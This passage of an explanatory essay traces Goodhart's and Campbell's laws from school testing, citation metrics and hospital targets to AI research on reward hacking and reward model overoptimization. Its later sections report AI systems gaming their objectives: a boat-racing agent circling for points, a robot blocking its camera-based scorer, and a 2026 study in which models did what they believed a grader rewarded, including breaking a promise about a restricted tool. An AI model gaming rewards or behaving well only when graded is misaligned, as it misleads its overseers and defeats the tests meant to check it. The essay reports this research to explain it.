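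Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron compared Kentucky's results on the state and federal tests in *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System* (1998). Between 1992 and 1994, reading scores among fourth-graders (aged nine or ten) rose by about three-quarters of a standard deviation on the state test, enough to lift an average pupil above roughly 77 per cent of those tested two years earlier. Reading scores on the federal test didn't rise. In mathematics, scores rose on both tests between 1992 and 1996, but the federal gain was only about a quarter as large as the state one and was typical of states without a scheme like Kentucky's.

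Some of the gap could reflect differences in what the two tests covered, since a school that teaches the state's curriculum well should do best on the state's test. It is hard to believe that this explains the reading scores, which rose greatly on one test and not at all on the other. The state test had plainly stopped measuring improvement in reading, and it exaggerated improvement in mathematics about fourfold. But the comparison concerns change over time, so it doesn't show whether the state test could still distinguish strong schools from weak ones. It also cannot separate Campbell's two laws, because drilling pupils in the test both inflates the score and takes time from other teaching.

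### The h-index and scientific awards

In 2005 the physicist Jorge Hirsch proposed the h-index as a measure of a scientist's research. A scientist has an h-index of 20 if 20 of their papers have at least 20 citations each. Universities and funders soon began using it in decisions about jobs and grants. In *The h-index is no longer an effective correlate of scientific reputation* (2021), Vladlen Koltun and David Hafner compared it with scientific awards, which committees of scientists give on their own judgement. They analysed millions of papers and hundreds of millions of citations in biology, computer science, economics and physics.

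The correlation between h-index and awards had fallen substantially, and in physics it was about zero by 2019. Koltun and Hafner connect this decline with changes in authorship, although it looks like an ideal case for the maxim. If a paper has 1,000 authors and 500 citations, all 1,000 can count it in full towards their h-index. When Koltun and Hafner divided each paper's citations among its authors, so that each of the 1,000 received half a citation, the resulting index tracked awards much better.

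Author lists may have grown partly because scientists wanted credit on more papers, as the maxim would predict. They also grew because particle detectors and genome projects need hundreds of people, and that growth would have damaged the h-index even if no university had ever used it. In Kentucky, the federal test showed what happened without stakes, but there is no group of physicists whose careers the h-index could not affect. The study is therefore good evidence that the h-index became a worse measure but weak evidence that its use as a target was the reason, and much the same is true of the evidence on £M3.

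### Hospital waiting times in England and Scotland

The English health service offers a better comparison, with the opposite result. From 2000 the government limited how long patients could wait for planned hospital treatment, lowering the maximum from 18 months in 2001 to six months by the end of 2005. It published each hospital's figures, and managers who missed the targets could lose their jobs. Critics called the regime "targets and terror". Scotland had a similar health service, also free to patients, but did not adopt the regime.

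In *Did 'Targets and Terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (2008), Carol Propper and colleagues compared England with Scotland. They measured the share of people on the waiting list who had waited more than six, nine and twelve months, and subtracted the change in Scotland from the change in England. For instance, if the share waiting over six months had fallen by ten percentage points in England and four in Scotland, they would attribute six points of the fall to the targets. The size of the effect depended on whether they used published or unpublished Scottish figures, but with either set, the targets shortened long waits in England.

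Hospitals could have managed this by neglecting whatever the government wasn't counting, as Campbell would have expected. In *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (2010), Propper and colleagues looked for such damage but found no sign that hospitals had diverted effort from less closely watched work or that patients left in worse health. They could check only for harm that appears in hospital records, so they may have missed some. Even so, a regime with severe penalties and strong incentives to cheat produced a real improvement in what it targeted.

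This is hard to reconcile with "ceases to be a good measure" as a universal rule. A long wait is bad in itself for someone in pain, so waiting time is much closer to the goal than a test score is to an education or £M3 was to inflation. Hospitals can still falsify the recorded wait, but the surest way to shorten it is to treat the patient. In Strathern's own sense, however, the maxim may hold even here. Once the target has succeeded and almost nobody in any hospital waits longer than the limit, patients can no longer use the share who do to tell which hospital is quickest.

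## How AI researchers took up the two laws, 2010 to 2026

The people in these cases, from police officers to hospital managers, knew which figures mattered and could change their behaviour to suit them. A computer program can fail in a similar way without being aware of a target, just by searching for whatever scores highest.

### From economic policy to the goals of machines

AI writers first encountered Goodhart's law on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and the future of AI. *The Importance of Goodhart's Law* was the first post there to discuss it by name. GreaterWrong, a mirror of the forum, dates the post to 13 March 2010. Its author, who used the name blogospheroid, wrote mostly about governments and companies, and mentioned AI only as a possible solution, since a machine that could work out in full what people want would not need a proxy. In AI writing, a proxy is the measurable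 quantity that designers train or select a system to increase in place of the real goal.

*Goodhart's Law and Genies* applied the 1975 wording to an AI's goals. A note on the essay dates its writing to 2010, but it probably went online no earlier than 2018, since the comments under it mention a paper from that year. In its example, a very powerful robot has to supply a mango. Every mango so far has been less than a metre across and has contained at least a million strands of mango DNA, and nothing else has met both conditions. The robot could meet them by making a small yellow ball full of mango DNA. The conditions had always identified mangoes before because nobody had been able to make such a ball.

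LessWrong's definition changed in the same direction. An early version of its wiki page *Goodhart's law* described an indicator that becomes the target "of a social or economic policy". A later version described a proxy that becomes "the target of optimization pressure", which doesn't require a policy or people for it to act on.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) listed Goodhart's law among six sources of reward hacking, in which a system finds an easy way to score well that defeats its designer's purpose. The paper gives the example of an office-cleaning robot that ordinarily uses more bleach the more it cleans. If its designers reward it for using bleach, it may pour the bleach down the drain.

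This is a statistical regularity that collapses under pressure, as Goodhart described in 1975. But Amodei and colleagues quoted a version in which a metric used as a target "ceases to be a good metric". This is Strathern's sentence with "metric" in place of "measure". They credited it to the 1984 reprint of Goodhart's paper and cited neither Strathern nor Campbell. Ten years later, the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) still gives Strathern's sentence as Goodhart's law.

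Reward hacking, also called specification gaming, occurs when an AI system satisfies the literal objective its designers gave it without achieving what they wanted. Later in 2016, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI described the best-known case, a program that had learned to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, and OpenAI had assumed that a high score would mean a good race. The program found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, hitting other boats and catching fire. It never finished the race, but on average it scored about a fifth more than human players.

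Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, has collected dozens of such cases. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) mention a robot that fooled the model scoring it by moving between the camera and the object it was supposed to grasp. Like Campbell's examples, these cases became known because something had gone wrong, so they do not show how often proxies fail. Skalse and colleagues also cite an experiment that is a better guide. Pan and colleagues deliberately built imperfect proxies for nine settings, and reward hacking occurred in five.

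### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Scott Garrabrant, an AI researcher, distinguished four mechanisms of Goodhart's law in a LessWrong post, dated 30 December 2017 on the EA Forum. Manheim and Garrabrant expanded on them in their 2018 paper.

Regressional failure is the simplest. If a measure equals the goal plus some random error, anyone who picks the highest scores is partly picking the luckiest errors. Suppose that the goal and the error are independent and that both follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0. Then:

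expected goal = measured score × variance of goal ÷ (variance of goal + variance of error)

If the goal and the error have equal variances, a score of 4 means an expected goal of 2 and an expected error of 2. If the error has a third of the goal's variance, the expected goal is 3. Connecticut's road deaths were likely to fall after a record year for the same reason. This mechanism causes disappointment but no harm, because a higher score still means a higher expected goal. With equal variances, for example, raising the score from 4 to 6 raises the expected goal from 2 to 3.

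In extremal failure, selection pushes the measure into a range where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an instrument that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. The ball of mango DNA looks like another example, but a commenter who had worked on the taxonomy called it a case of an underspecified goal.

Causal failure happens when an intervention changes the link between measure and goal. A planner might use wind speeds to choose a site for windmills and then build so many that they slow the wind. Adversarial failure requires a second party with different aims. In a story that may not be true, British officials in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

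Goodhart's own case best fits the causal mechanism, because the 1971 reform changed the link between money, incomes and interest rates that had helped to justify it. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026), a mathematical paper on scored reporting, also connects the causal mechanism with both Goodhart's law and the Lucas critique. Campbell's law fits the adversarial mechanism, as Manheim and Garrabrant say, although they warn that their categories "do not match what was originally discussed". The scheme has no separate category for Campbell's claim that an indicator corrupts the process it monitors, so lost teaching time, for instance, counts as damage only if the goal includes it.

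### True scores that rise and then fall

Researchers working on chatbots turned the saying into a measurable claim. To train a chatbot, a company typically asks people which of two answers they prefer, trains a reward model to predict their choices, and then optimises the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is a proxy for human judgement, and researchers had often seen answers get worse when they optimised the chatbot too hard for its scores. Measuring the effect was expensive because it required many human judgements.

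Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the expense by replacing the people with a large reward model, which they called the "gold" model. They used its 100,000 comparisons between pairs of answers to train and check smaller proxy models. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score. Like the federal test in Kentucky, the gold score was a second measure that was not a target.

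They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. In reinforcement learning, training repeatedly adjusts the language model itself so that its answers score higher. Gao and colleagues measured how far each method had moved the answers from the original model's by a statistical distance called the KL divergence, and wrote d for its square root. Two curves fitted the gold score R:

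best-of-n: R = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × log d)

In both formulas, α sets the early gain and β sets how quickly it turns into a loss. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, for example, the best-of-n score starts at 0, peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5 (picking the best of about 1,400 answers), and returns to 0 when d is 5. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data with n up to 1,000, then confirmed it with n up to 60,000. Larger proxy models had a smaller β, and more training data also reduced the damage.

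Regressional failure with normally distributed errors cannot explain these curves, because it never makes the goal fall. Gao and colleagues attributed the fall mainly to extremal failure. For example, a proxy may learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and optimisation then produces answers far longer than any the proxy learned from. They doubted that their models were capable enough for adversarial failure.

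Best-of-n sampling shows most clearly what changed when AI researchers borrowed the law. A regularity can fail under optimisation alone, even if nobody cheats or changes their behaviour. In 1972 banks and companies were not trying to cheat, but they did respond to new opportunities. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes the same kinds of answers whether or not a proxy will choose among them, yet picking the answer the proxy scores highest from a large enough pile still makes the true score fall.

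The "true" score in this experiment also came from a model, though. Gao and colleagues could measure how far a proxy departed from this gold model, but not how far the gold model departed from what people want. The proxy and gold models also had the same basic design, so they may have shared mistakes that the experiment could not detect. The paper is more careful than most about the history. It quotes Strathern's wording, credits the modern formulation to Hoskin, and cites Campbell and Goodhart for many of the key ideas.

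Later experiments extended the result. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, found the effect in a wide range of simulated environments. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the reward-model experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, up from 6 billion in the 2022 experiment. They also asked how much optimisation a given amount of data can support, and concluded that the achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of either the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller.

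More data therefore increases the gain only slowly. If the gain were exactly proportional to that square root, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by about 40 per cent. Optimising further than the data supports adds nothing to the gain and risks reducing it. The formula fitted very well, although a plain logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the formula on human preferences.

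*Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of legal reasoning models, proposes a measure that comes close to Goodhart's original wording. It tracks the correlation between the proxy and the true reward during training, which should stay near 1 and drifts towards 0 or below when the proxy fails. The measure requires a true reward, which developers seldom have outside experiments.

### How much harm the errors can do

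In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, where further optimising the measure does nothing for the goal, from a strong one, where it harms the goal. They study mathematically when each occurs, treating the measure as the goal plus an independent error, as in the regressional example, but allowing other distributions.

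The outcome depends on the tails of the error, meaning how common extreme values are. Adult height has light tails, since nobody is ten times as tall as the average, while wealth has heavy tails, since some people are many thousands of times richer than the average. When errors have heavy tails and the goal does not, a very high score almost always comes from a huge error and gives almost no information about the goal. Picking the top scorer is then eventually no better than picking at random.

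Suppose a measure has a correlation of 0.99 with the goal. If its errors are normal, El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rough formula implies that it remains useful for picking the best of about 50 billion candidates. With heavy-tailed errors and a goal that has an upper limit, they advise against selecting anything narrower than the top 14 per cent. In that case, selecting the top 1 per cent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

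In one simulation, researchers chose among 100,000 versions of a program that recommends content to a user. The measure they used to choose underestimated how addictive the content was, but its correlation with the goal was still 0.8. The version that scored highest on the measure scored 986 on the goal, while the best available version would have scored 56,539.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that the error is independent of the goal. When both are normally distributed and the goal varies more than the error, the correlation between the measure and the goal shrinks towards zero among the top scorers, but the goal keeps rising. They call this case benign. It resembles Strathern's example of the 2.1 degree when teaching has really improved, because employers learn less from the grade even though the students are better.

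They also give an example in which large errors tend to accompany low values of the goal. Optimisation then drives the goal down to its minimum, and faster when the error's tail is lighter. With a shape parameter of 3, once the required score is high, doubling it cuts the goal's expected value to about a quarter. With a shape parameter of 4, which gives a lighter tail, doubling it cuts that value to about an eighth. Heavier tails are therefore not always worse, and how the error depends on the goal can matter just as much.

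This may help to explain why Gao and colleagues saw true scores fall. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that with heavy-tailed errors a chatbot can earn an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than before training, even if its developers penalise it for moving away from the original model. But the reward models they examined appeared to have light tails, which should have made them fairly safe. Gao and colleagues may have got a different result because they used different models, but a more likely reason is that the errors were not independent. A reward model makes its worst mistakes on unusual answers, and optimisation leads the chatbot to give more of those answers.

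*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) adds that best-of-n sampling avoids the severe form of this failure for some heavy-tailed rewards. In Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy's model (*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, 2026), a very capable system that maximises a proxy causes a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about what people want. A well-chosen proxy can still improve on the present if designers limit how hard the system optimises, which the paper calls "Goldilocks' Law".

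### Models that learn what the grader wants

By 2026 the adversarial mechanism that Gao and colleagues had set aside was no longer a remote possibility. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a case in which a user asked a model in training for a random odd number. A stray note in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.

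A model that optimizes for its grader's approval and one that optimizes for doing the task behave identically as long as the grader rewards the right thing. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI trained one copy of a model on invented documents in which the grader rewards one style of programming and OpenAI's leadership prefers another. They trained a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. If the first copy used the style its grader was said to reward 80 per cent of the time, and the second copy used that same style 30 per cent of the time, the gap in the grader's favour would be 50 percentage points.

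They applied this to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training. The gap in the grader's favour grew during reinforcement learning, while the gaps for other authorities, such as users and developers, stayed near zero. In another test, a model had to promise not to use a restricted tool and then could not finish its task without it. Whether a late version kept its promise depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded. To check the method, they tried it on a different model, which Redwood Research had trained to exploit its rewards, and the gap rose from 33 points to 86.

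Their post doesn't mention Goodhart or Campbell, but the result is close to Campbell's law. The schools in Texarkana paid contractors for test scores, and the contractors coached students in the answers. A model that learns what its grader rewards may likewise behave well on a safety test because it has learned what the test rewards. A good result then doesn't show how the model will behave when nobody is grading it. But the evidence comes from a single training run and from models that had not yet had safety training.
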